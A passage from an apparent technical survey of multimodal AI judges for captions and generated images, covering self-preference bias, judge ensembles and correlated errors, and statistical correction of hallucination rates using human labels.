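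The experiment measured likelihood in only one model, and it doesn't show that a high likelihood causes a high score. Llama-4 judged captions from several models fairly well, which would be impossible if it had simply approved the likeliest sentences.

### Scores without supporting evidence

A judge's written reasons might show whether its score has any basis. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested this with 173,810 descriptions of fantasy characters and a generated portrait for each. Six small open models, with 450 million to 8 billion parameters, scored how well each portrait matched its description from 0 to 100 and gave reasons. One description was of a twelve-foot figure in flowing garments decorated with plants, but the portrait showed a person in modern formal clothes. Qwen2-VL gave the pair 100, while LLaVA-1.6 and two other models gave it 0.

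A program extracted phrases such as "long silver hair" from each description and looked for them, or for phrases with a similar meaning, in the judge's reasons. It then computed a "Bluffing Coefficient":

B = S − P + N

S is the judge's score divided by 100. P is the share of the description's phrases that the judge calls present in its reasons, and N is the share it calls missing, with distinctive phrases counting for more. If a judge gives a score of 90 and confirms 40% of the phrases, B is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, which suggests the score is too high for the evidence.

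The formula can also penalise honest criticism. A judge that gives a score of 30, confirms 10% of the phrases and says that 30% are missing also gets 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.50, although its low score fits its reasons. The separate rate of unsupported high scores is therefore more useful. It counts scores of at least 70 whose reasons confirm less than 30% of the phrases, excluding reasons that mostly copy the description. The rate was 22.3% for the smallest model, LFM2-VL, and 6.0% for LLaVA-1.6 (7B).

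These rates are probably too high. The descriptions were 150–250 words long, but the prompt limited the reasons to fewer than 40 words, so even a careful judge couldn't mention everything it had checked. The program also compares the reasons only with the description. If a judge writes that the character has silver hair because the description says so, the phrase counts as evidence even if the hair in the portrait is black. Two experts reviewed 10,000 of the classifications using the description, the score and the reasons, so they couldn't catch this mistake either.

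The measure can identify scores with thin explanations, but it can't tell whether the judge used the image.

### Checks to run on a judge

Running the judge on about 100 labelled sentences or claims, with and without the images, shows how much it relies on the text. Without the images, a judge that has a CANNOT TELL option should choose it for almost everything. If the judge has to either flag or pass each item, the test is how much its sensitivity and specificity change between the two runs. For example, if it flags 15 of 20 hallucinations with the images and 12 without them, and flags 8 of 80 correct sentences both times, most of its apparent skill comes from the wording.

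The individual verdicts are worth comparing as well as the totals. Running the judge twice with the images shows how many verdicts change by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), GPT-4o and Doubao agreed more closely with people who had the image when the models received only text than when they also received the image. This is another reason not to rely on agreement with people alone.

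Pairing each caption with another caption's image is an easy way to detect a judge that almost entirely ignores images. But a judge can pass this test by recognising the general subject. A harder version uses a similar image, such as a market stall with three crates instead of four, and checks the claims that are true of only one of the two images. The verdicts on those claims should change, while the verdicts on claims that are true of both should not. The same test works for a generated image if the replacement comes from a slightly different prompt.

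**Reordering the sentences** tests whether position affects a judge that receives the whole caption and scores each sentence. The tester first replaces pronouns with nouns so that each sentence still makes sense, then moves the opening sentence to the end and a later one to the front. If the scores change with the order, position is affecting the judge. If the original opening sentence keeps its high score wherever it appears, its general wording is the more likely cause. Reordering has no effect on a judge that receives one sentence at a time, so the tester instead compares the share of errors the judge misses in opening sentences with the share it misses in later ones.

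## Judges that favour their own or related models

In a caption for a photograph, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models score the caption. Most gave it a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave its own caption the maximum score of 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761.

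The simplest explanation is that Gemini misread the photograph twice. A model that mistakes wood for beehives when it writes a caption will probably do the same when it checks the caption, because it processes the image the same way both times. Another model also has weaknesses, but they may be different ones.

Familiar wording may also play a part. A captioner mostly writes words to which it assigns high probability, and it still does so when it judges them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this for text, using models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. No model judged its own answers, but some answers came from the judge's family. A typical token had a probability of about 50% for a judge of the same family and 25% for a judge of another. Judges favoured their own family's answers, and accounting for these probabilities reduced the estimated effect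 by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that familiar wording causes the preference. Koyama and colleagues propose the same explanation for captions but don't test it.

A model may also score its own captions highly because they are better. If 5% of its sentences contain errors and 20% of a rival's do, any accurate judge will favour it. Awuni and colleagues show how much this can distort measurements of bias. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, Qwen looked strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.4), but these figures mostly tracked the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

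They then kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the wins, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other three averaged 42.1%. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Yi's preference had not been visible earlier because its answers were weaker.

### Philautia-Eval

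Koyama and colleagues' method for captions, Philautia-Eval, also compares different judges on the same material. It has three steps:

1. Each of the 12 models writes a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, which gives 54,000 captions.
2. Each model scores every caption from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without. This gives 54,000 × 12 × 2 = 1,296,000 scores, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1.
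3. The researchers average the scores for each pair of generator and judge, and standardise the resulting 12-by-12 table, first by judge and then by generator.

If sᵢⱼ is the average score that judge j gives to the captions of generator i, the standardisation is

uᵢⱼ = (sᵢⱼ − mean of judge j's scores) ÷ standard deviation of judge j's scores

zᵢⱼ = (uᵢⱼ − mean of generator i's u values) ÷ standard deviation of generator i's u values

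The first line removes differences in strictness between judges. DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 0.819, and Molmo only 0.490. The second line removes differences in caption quality, as far as the judges agree on it. A model's self-score is the value of z for its own captions. A positive value means the model rated them higher than the other judges did, relative to each judge's usual scores.

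Here is an invented example with three models. Each cell gives the average score s, then u, then z:

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 → 1.22 → **0.18** | 0.80 → 0.93 → −1.31 | 0.80 → 1.41 → 1.12 |
| B | 0.80 → 0.00 → 0.17 | 0.70 → 0.46 → **1.13** | 0.60 → −0.71 → −1.30 |
| C | 0.70 → −1.22 → −0.41 | 0.30 → −1.39 → −0.97 | 0.60 → −0.71 → **1.38** |

Model A gives its own captions 0.90, the highest score in the table, but its self-score is only 0.18 because the other judges also rank those captions first. Model C gives its own captions 0.60, the same as B's. It still has the highest self-score, because A and B both rank C's captions clearly last.

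In the real data, all 12 self-scores were positive, both with and without reference captions:

| Model | Self-score without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.26 | above 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
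| Gemma-3-4B | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 1.09 | 2.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | 2.62 |

If models didn't tend to favour themselves, each self-score would be about as likely to be negative as positive, and the chance of all 12 being positive, as they were, would be roughly 1 in 4,096. The scores aren't fully independent, so this figure is only a guide, but luck is an unlikely explanation. Reference captions don't reliably reduce the bias, since they lowered the self-score for some models and raised it for others.

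Some related models also favoured each other. Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision all use a Qwen language model, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive. Of the 495 possible groups of four models, only one had more than 9 positive scores. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on captions from a larger LLaVA-NeXT model.

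Models that favour each other don't always have a known common ancestor. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, but outsiders can't tell why because OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data or design.

### What self-scores can show without human labels

Philautia-Eval compares each judge with the other judges, so it doesn't show which of them is right. Suppose one model correctly identifies a rare bird in its caption, but the other 11 don't recognise the species and mark the caption down. The first model will get a positive self-score even though its judgment was correct. If all 12 models miss the same error, the self-scores won't reveal it.

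Captions with a visible error are better evidence of overrating. Besides the beehive caption, DeepSeek-VL2 scored its own caption that called a bow a blowgun at 0.940, and LLaVA-1.5 scored one of its own that mistook rice crispy balls for marshmallows at 0.932. But Koyama and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the bias, so they don't show how common it is.

The size of a self-score is also hard to interpret, because the last step divides by how much the judges disagree about a generator. If 11 judges agreed and the generator's own score was only slightly higher, its self-score would be the maximum possible for 12 judges, √11 or about 3.32. InternVL2.5's self-score of 3.03 therefore shows that its rating of its own captions stood out from the other judges' ratings, but the inflation could be small. One extreme judge can also lower a self-score by widening the spread. With references,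 LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low (−3.25) that Qwen's self-score was 0.49, compared with 0.93 when LLaVA-1.5 was excluded.

The prompt instructed judges to assess the "selection of important content" and to penalise redundancy. A model that mentions a dog's collar in its own captions will probably also favour captions that mention it when it judges. Some of the preference may therefore concern which details to include, which has little to do with hallucination.

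Human labels would help to interpret the scores. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges of text, defines self-preference as

self-preference = (judge − people) − (control judges − people)

where each term is how often someone prefers the answers of the judge's own model or family. Suppose a judge prefers them 70% of the time, people 60% and the control judges 55%. The self-preference is 10 − (−5) = 15 points. The same 15 points would come from simply subtracting 55 from 70, since the human figure cancels out when everyone assesses the same answers. The labels are still useful because they show where the 15 points come from. Ten are the judge overrating its own answers, and the other five are the control judges underrating them.

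Because such labels are expensive, some researchers use other models to estimate quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) combines the verdicts of three models, which agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs of answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) selects pairs of answers that several reference models score almost equally, so a judge's preference for either answer probably reflects bias. Both methods can inherit errors that the other models share.

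Awuni and colleagues checked their result against human verdicts. For 248 pairs on which two annotators agreed, adding the human verdict to the statistical model left the same-family effect almost unchanged (0.370 before and 0.382 after), so quality differences that people could detect didn't explain the preference. The check is noisy, since the annotators gave the same verdict on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled.

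### Separating self-preference from difficulty

The human labels in HalDec-Bench make it possible to check whether judges miss their own errors. Gemini-3-Pro's AUROC on its own captions was only 54.2%, but every other judge also did badly on those captions, so much of the low score must be due to errors that are hard for any judge to detect.

A fairer test compares each model with an outside judge of similar ability. The table uses the judge from another company whose average AUROC on the other seven captioners was closest:

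| Captions by | The model as its own judge: other captions → its own | Outside judge: other captions → these |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 (109B) | 72.1 → 59.9 | GPT-5-mini: 73.4 → 73.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 → 58.2 | Qwen-2.5 (32B): 66.5 → 66.1 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 → 69.8 | Gemini-3-Pro: 80.4 → 75.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.5 → 54.2 | GPT-5: 80.4 → 60.4 |

Llama-4 and GPT-4o did much worse when judging their own captions, which outside judges handled with almost no trouble. This is good evidence that both models have a specific weakness in judging their own output. The weakness also extends to a related model's output, since Llama-4 (400B) fell from 73.2% to 64.7% on captions from the smaller Llama-4.

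The evidence is weaker for the two newest models. On GPT-5's captions, GPT-5's score fell by 4.6 points more than Gemini-3-Pro's, which is within the margin of error for these smaller samples. On Gemini-3-Pro's captions, Gemini-3-Pro's score fell by 29.3 points and GPT-5's by 20.0. The extra 9.3 points could be self-preference, but a judge that is guessing scores 50% however good it is elsewhere, so Gemini-3-Pro, the stronger judge, had further to fall.

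Saito and colleagues also labelled captions by Qwen-2.5 (32B) and Gemma-3 (27B), and both models were much worse at judging their own captions than they were on average. GPT-4o gave higher scores to its own wrong sentences than to Llama-4's. This difference alone doesn't prove favouritism, because GPT-4o's errors may be subtler.

For text, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, removed the effect of difficulty more directly. They took cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge voted for it anyway. They then replaced that answer with another model's answer to the same question that had also lost to the rival:

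self-preference = P(vote for its own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own worse answer with an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points higher than for other models' worse answers. On questions about long texts, the probability was 7.6 points lower for its own worse answers than for other models'. Across the experiments, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference were no longer statistically significant. Many judges had apparently chosen their own wrong answers because they couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

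The same test would work for captions. The tester would collect wrong sentences about the same photograph from the judge and from other models, match them by type of error, and compare the scores the judge gives them. If the judge accepts "four crates" equally often whichever model wrote it, the problem is poor counting rather than favouring its own captions.

A judge can do well on HalDec-Bench and badly on Philautia-Eval, or the reverse, because they measure different things. If a judge added 10 points to every sentence it had written, its AUROC on those sentences wouldn't change, because their order would stay the same. But its self-score would rise, and so would its place in a ranking of captioners. The AUROC on a judge's own captions is therefore the relevant measure for finding errors, while inflated averages matter more for ranking models.

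### Judges from other families

Using a judge unrelated to any of the captioners is the obvious precaution when ranking them, but an outside judge helps find errors only if it is good enough. GPT-5-mini was 13 points better than Llama-4 (109B) at judging Llama-4's captions. On GPT-5's captions, however, only Gemini-3-Pro was a better judge than GPT-5. A strong model may therefore be the best available judge of its own captions, even if it misses more errors in them than it would in another model's.

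A judge and a generator from different developers can still be related. Molmo and Eagle2, for example, both contain a Qwen language model, although their names don't show it. Anyone choosing a judge should check which language model and image encoder it uses, and whether it was trained on captions by the generator or a close relative. Providers of closed models often don't publish these details, so comparing several judges on the same captions may be the only way to detect a preference for related models.

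### Ensembles of judges

Koyama and colleagues' remedy, Pomms, combines the scores of several judges. A program adds one judge at a time and learns how much weight to give each, using about 26,000 captions that people had rated. Agreement in the table is Kendall's tau-b, multiplied by 100. It is 100 when the judge ranks captions exactly as people do and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. Nebula and Flickr8k-Expert are collections of human ratings, and the last column is a summary of the preference for the judges' own captions:

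| Judges | Agreement on Nebula | Agreement on Flickr8k-Expert | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| + InternVL2.5-8B | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
| + Eagle2-9B | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| + LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |

The first addition made the preference worse, because InternVL2.5 has the strongest self-preference of all 12 models. Koyama and colleagues favour the version with five judges, which cut the score for InternVL2.5's captions from 3.03 to 0.34 and for DeepSeek-VL2's from 2.00 to 0.67. But it agreed with people less well than GPT-4o alone did on Flickr8k-Expert. The version with three judges looks like a better compromise, because it had the highest agreement on that dataset and a preference of 0.45.

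Some of the reduction arises because Philautia-Eval defines preference as a difference from the other judges, and an average of several judges will naturally be closer to the rest than one judge is. A low value shows that no single judge dominates the ensemble, but it doesn't rule out that all the judges overrate the same generator.

Saito and colleagues' plain average of two judges needs no training. The table shows the change in AUROC compared with the better of the two judges:

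| Captions by | Llama-4 (109B) and GPT-5-mini | Llama-4 (109B) and Llama-4 (400B) |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| LLaVA | +2.7 | +2.4 |
| Qwen-2 | +3.4 | +3.9 |
| GPT-4o | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| CogVLM | +3.2 | +2.2 |
| Llama-4 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | +1.7 | 0.0 |

The mixed pair gained 2.7 points on average, and the two Llama-4 models gained 2.3. Averaging the scores from five runs of Llama-4 (109B) gained about as much, so a good part of the benefit probably comes from smoothing out random variation. That smoothing does not reduce a judge's consistent preference for its own or related models.

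The only loss was on Llama-4's captions, where one member of the pair was judging its own output. The problem is clearer with the pair of Llama-4 models. Averaging them improved on either model alone but still reached only 65.8% on those captions, compared with 73.0% for GPT-5-mini by itself. It is better to leave a judge out of the average when it would be scoring its own captions.

### Why shared errors limit an ensemble

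Averaging cancels errors only if the judges make different ones. If three judges all mistake wood for beehives, their average will be just as wrong. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges an ensemble is worth:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0, nine judges count as nine, and with ρ = 1, they count as one.

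*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine language models used as judges. The panel was therefore worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more equally correlated judges would have raised that number to no more than about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

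*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of judges to check labels for online products, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. At these correlations, two judges from the same family work out to 1.3 independent judges, and two from different families to 1.5. The paper's 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Adding a model from a second family therefore helps more than adding another prompt for the same model, but even unrelated judges share many errors.

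The mix of model families on a judging panel can also affect which model wins. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that represented all four families equally.

### Images that a multimodal model has selected

A judge can be too lenient on an output that neither it nor a related model made, when another model has already selected that output using similar criteria. Many people generate several images for a prompt and let a multimodal model pick the best. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared this method with reinforcement learning, which trains the generator by rewarding images that pass an automatic check.

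For each of 398 prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made 16 images. InternVL3.5-8B picked the one with the highest VQAScore (its probability of "Yes"). The trained version of the same generator made only one image per prompt. People and automatic judges then decided whether each image was correct:

| Assessed by | Picked images correct | Trained generator's images correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
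| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |
| Object detector with colour check | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B passed 95.0% of the correct images from each source, but it passed 34.7% of the wrong picked images and only 18.8% of the trained generator's wrong images. Of the picked images, 70.4% were correct, so 0.950 × 70.4% + 0.347 × 29.6% = 77.1% passed. Of the trained generator's images, 75.9% were correct, so 0.950 × 75.9% + 0.188 × 24.1% = 76.6% passed. The additional false passes among the picked images hid the trained generator's advantage.

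The likely cause is how the images were selected. A multimodal model chose each picked image over 15 others, so any error in it is probably one that such models miss. In one example, the judge passed an image in which the mouse lies in the bowl instead of in the place given in the prompt.

InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both use a Qwen3 language model, so the leniency could have been a family trait. Bhatnagar therefore added Idefics3-8B, which uses Llama 3.1, and a larger Qwen model. The table gives the share of wrong images that each judge passed, including a second check with newly drawn images:

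| Judge | First check: picked | First check: trained generator | Second check: picked | Second check: trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% | 18.8% | 40.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% | 14.6% | 35.7% | 7.9% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% | 17.7% | 35.7% | 10.1% |

Using a judge from another model family or a larger judge did not solve the problem. However, the untrained generator was especially bad at positions such as "left of", and the judges greatly understated the trained generator's advantage on those prompts. The leniency may therefore partly reflect the judges' weakness on positions, as well as the selection itself.

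The object detector was biased the other way. It passed 89.7% of the trained generator's correct images but 78.9% of the correct picked images. The generator had trained on rewards from a similar detector, and both detectors used the same CLIP model to check colours. When Bhatnagar replaced that model with one trained elsewhere, the detector still favoured the trained generator on prompts with colours, but the gap fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second. A judge can therefore share a bias with the reward because they work in a similar way, even if they have no component in common. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge of a different kind from both the picker and the reward, or checking the selected images by hand.

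If someone keeps the captions that one judge scores highest and then uses a similar judge to count the remaining errors, the count will probably be too low. Saito and colleagues avoided this by using human labels to measure the errors that remained after filtering.

### Generators trained on a judge's feedback

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* faces a similar risk. Its method, Hindsight Twins, trains image generators on criticism from Qwen3-VL-32B, and its main judge is the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. An improvement could therefore mean that the generator has learned what Qwen models like. To check this, the researchers used GenEval, an older benchmark that relies on an object detector, as well as their second judge, InternVL3.5-38B:

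| Generator | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-38B | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

All three measures rose for all three generators, so a quirk of Qwen models can't fully explain the gains. Bhatnagar's results suggest that the detector is the more valuable check, since multimodal models from different families can be lenient about the same images. The detector's gains were smaller, but GenEval uses different prompts and its scores were already high, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

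Even when judges agree on whether an image matches its prompt, they can miss other things the generator has learned. In one experiment, the researchers told the critic to add warm sunset light whenever it rewrote a prompt. After training with two of the methods tested, the generators put sunset light in 82.1% to 99.6% of their images, compared with 1.4% to 2.7% before training. One of these methods still raised Qwen-Image-2512's score for matching the prompt from 31.8 to 37.6, because none of the judge's questions were about the light. A third method, Hindsight Twins, kept the rate at 1.2% to 2.4% by training only on the difference between two versions of the critic's description, one with the error and one with the correction. The unwanted sunset light appears in both versions, so it largely cancels out.

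## Checking the judge against people and correcting its numbers

Two automatic judges can agree and both be wrong, so people also have to look at the images. A tester has several people label a sample of the judged items without seeing the judge's verdicts. The tester then measures how well these people agree with each other, and calculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each generator and each kind of claim.

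### Drawing the sample

A single figure for all items can hide large differences, because some generators' errors are much harder to detect than others', and judges do badly on numbers and directions. The tester can sort sentences by what they claim, such as a number, a direction or the text of a sign, but can't sort them by type of error until someone has found the errors.

A random sample from each group is fair, but it contains few errors if the generator is good. For example, about 13 of 200 random sentences by GPT-5 would be wrong. If the judge flags nine of those 13, its estimated sensitivity is 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 87%.

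One way to include more errors in the sample is to have a judge select it, as Gemma 3 did for part of the SHEEP dataset. The sample then includes the judge's false alarms and leaves out every error it missed. If the same judge were tested on that sample, its sensitivity would look perfect.

SHEEP's human-written errors are another option, and *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* reports that annotators agreed with each other most on these. Ten judges' scores on the human-written answers correlated fairly well with their scores on answers from each of five models (0.71 to 0.92), so human-written answers can help compare judges. But Gemma 3 gave an acceptable label to 66% of the human-written answers and only 46–57% of the models' answers. Accuracy measured on human-written errors may therefore overstate a judge's accuracy on errors that models make.

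### Labelling the sample

The people who label the sample should see the image and the text, but not the judge's verdict or the generator's name. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, which tested automatic judgments of cultural values, such as equality or hierarchy, in generated images. Three people reviewed each of 60 images without knowing the automatic decisions or which model had proposed each piece of evidence.

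These reviewers started from a list of evidence that models had proposed and could add their own items, but they added only 17. The models may have found nearly everything, but people may also search less carefully when they start from a list. For hallucinations, it is safer to have people mark errors before they see any list.

Annotators also need to distinguish between different faults, and a separate question about badly drawn objects makes this easier. Kamath and colleagues included one when they checked the older benchmark GenEval. Three people labelled each image, and all three agreed on 85.1% of images.

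For three or more raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha instead of Cohen's kappa:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha can differ between groups of items. The SHEEP annotators agreed less on answers by Qwen3-VL than on answers by Gemma 3, and less in French than in Chinese. If a judge agrees poorly with people on one generator's output, the tester should check whether people also agree poorly with each other on that output.

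Percent agreement can be misleading when most answers are "no". One of Lyu and colleagues' automatic methods looked for signs that the people in an image wanted certainty or accepted ambiguity. It agreed with the human majority in 106 of 120 cases (88.3%), but in 104 of these both had found no signs. The method detected two of the 16 cases in which people did find signs, a sensitivity of 12.5%, and its kappa was only 0.20.

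A majority vote can settle the label when people disagree, so that disputed claims stay in the sample.

### How many flags are real errors

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and checks 1,000 sentences of which 65 are wrong, as in GPT-5's captions:

| | Wrong sentences | Correct sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45.5 | 93.5 | 139 |
| Not flagged | 19.5 | 841.5 | 861 |
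| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 139 sentences, but only about 46 of them contain a real error. Using the flagged rate as the hallucination rate would give 13.9% instead of 6.5%.

If 300 of the 1,000 sentences were wrong, three quarters of the same judge's flags would be right. A tester who measures the share of correct flags on one generator therefore can't assume it will hold for another, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

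### Correcting the hallucination rate

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the true rate can be recovered from the flagged rate. The flagged rate is the sum of the real errors that the judge catches and its false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

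In the example, this gives (0.139 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.039 ÷ 0.60 = 6.5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The formula can't be used if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because such a judge flags wrong and correct sentences equally often. It can also give a negative rate, such as −3.3% if this judge flagged only 8% of a new captioner's sentences. That result would be due either to chance or to the judge's specificity being higher than 90% on the new captions.

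The correction helps only with totals, such as a published hallucination rate or a ranking of generators. It doesn't show which of the 139 flags are false alarms.

For a ranking, each generator needs its own sensitivity and specificity. In this invented example, captioner B makes more errors than captioner A, but they are subtler. Each has written 1,000 sentences:

| | Captioner A | Captioner B |
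|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences | 100 | 120 |
| Wrong sentences flagged | 60 (60%) | 36 (30%) |
| Correct sentences flagged | 90 (10%) | 88 (10%) |
| Flagged rate | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| Corrected with the captioner's own sensitivity | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity (43.6%) | 14.9% | 7.1% |

B looks better by the flagged rate. Correcting each captioner's rate with the judge's sensitivity on that captioner's captions correctly shows that A hallucinates less. Correcting both rates with the pooled sensitivity makes the mistake worse, and B appears to hallucinate half as often as A. The judge's sensitivity could plausibly differ this much between captioners, since GPT-5 was much better at detecting errors in ShareGPT's captions than in GPT-4o's.

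### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The correction is very sensitive to specificity when errors are rare. If the judge's true specificity were 88% instead of 90%, the flagged rate of 13.9% would mean a hallucination rate of 3.3%. At 92%, it would mean 9.5%.

The approximate variance of the corrected rate shows where the uncertainty comes from:

variance = [F(1 − F)/N + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

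F is the flagged rate among N judged sentences, and p is the corrected rate. Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the tester measured on n₁ wrong and n₀ correct sentences. Suppose the judge checks 10,000 sentences, and people label 100 other sentences as wrong and 200 as correct to measure its accuracy. The 95% interval for p then runs from about 0% to 13%, which is too wide to be of much use.

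Having the judge check 100,000 sentences would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 correct sentences. With 2,000 correct sentences, the interval would shrink to about 4% to 9%. A tester who mainly collects errors will learn a lot about the judge's sensitivity but may still have a poor estimate of the hallucination rate.

For the same effort, people can estimate the error rate more precisely by labeling captions themselves than by correcting the judge's numbers. If they label 500 random sentences from the captioner and find 6.5% of them wrong, the margin of error is about 2.2 points. The correction formula makes more sense when a large earlier check has measured the judge's accuracy on that captioner.

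### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

The judge's verdicts can still make a direct human count more precise. Suppose people find errors in 7.0% of 500 random sentences, and the judge flags 16.0% of these sentences but only 13.9% of all 10,000. The sample happens to contain more suspicious sentences than usual, so 7.0% is probably a little too high. The adjusted estimate is

estimate = h + w × (F − f)

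where h is the human rate in the sample, f is the judge's flagged rate in the sample, and F is its flagged rate over all sentences. A good weight w is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong minus the share of unflagged sentences that are wrong. For this judge, that is about 33% − 2% = 0.31 before rounding the inputs more finely, or roughly 0.3. The estimate is therefore 7.0 + 0.3 × (13.9 − 16.0) = 6.4%.

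This helps more when the judge is more accurate. If the judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, the 500 human labels become about as informative as 600. If its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 99%, they become about as informative as 2,200. Setting w to 1, which adds the average difference between people and the judge, would make the estimate from the weaker judge less precise than one from the human labels alone.

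People can also label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged sentences, in mixed order so that they can't tell which is which. This finds more errors for the same effort:

| Judge's verdict | All sentences | Labelled by people | Found to be wrong | Estimated errors in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,390 | 250 | 82 (32.8%) | 456 |
| Not flagged | 8,610 | 250 | 6 (2.4%) | 207 |

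The estimated total is 663 errors in 10,000 sentences, or 6.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The judge flagged an estimated 456 of those 663 errors, a sensitivity of 69%. Without scaling the two groups back to their real sizes, the tester would get a hallucination rate of 17.6% (88 of 500) and a sensitivity of 93% (82 of 88), both far too high.

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) used weights of this kind to audit a system that checks generated images one requirement at a time. The audit sampled 1,000 decisions from different groups among 32,510 records and weighted the results to represent the full set. The system recognised only 61.8% of the requirements that the images met, and only 36.7% of those involving actions and similar roles. The reference labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so people still need to check this audit.

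### How closely judges match people

For generated images, judges can match people well on some criteria and not on others. Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *ImagenWorld*, had three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate images from 14 generators, including images that the generators had edited. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They compared each person with the average of the other two, and compared the judge with people in the same way:

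| Criterion | Rank correlation, one person with the others | Rank correlation, judge with people | Judge's average rating minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Coherence of the content | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Freedom from visual defects | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

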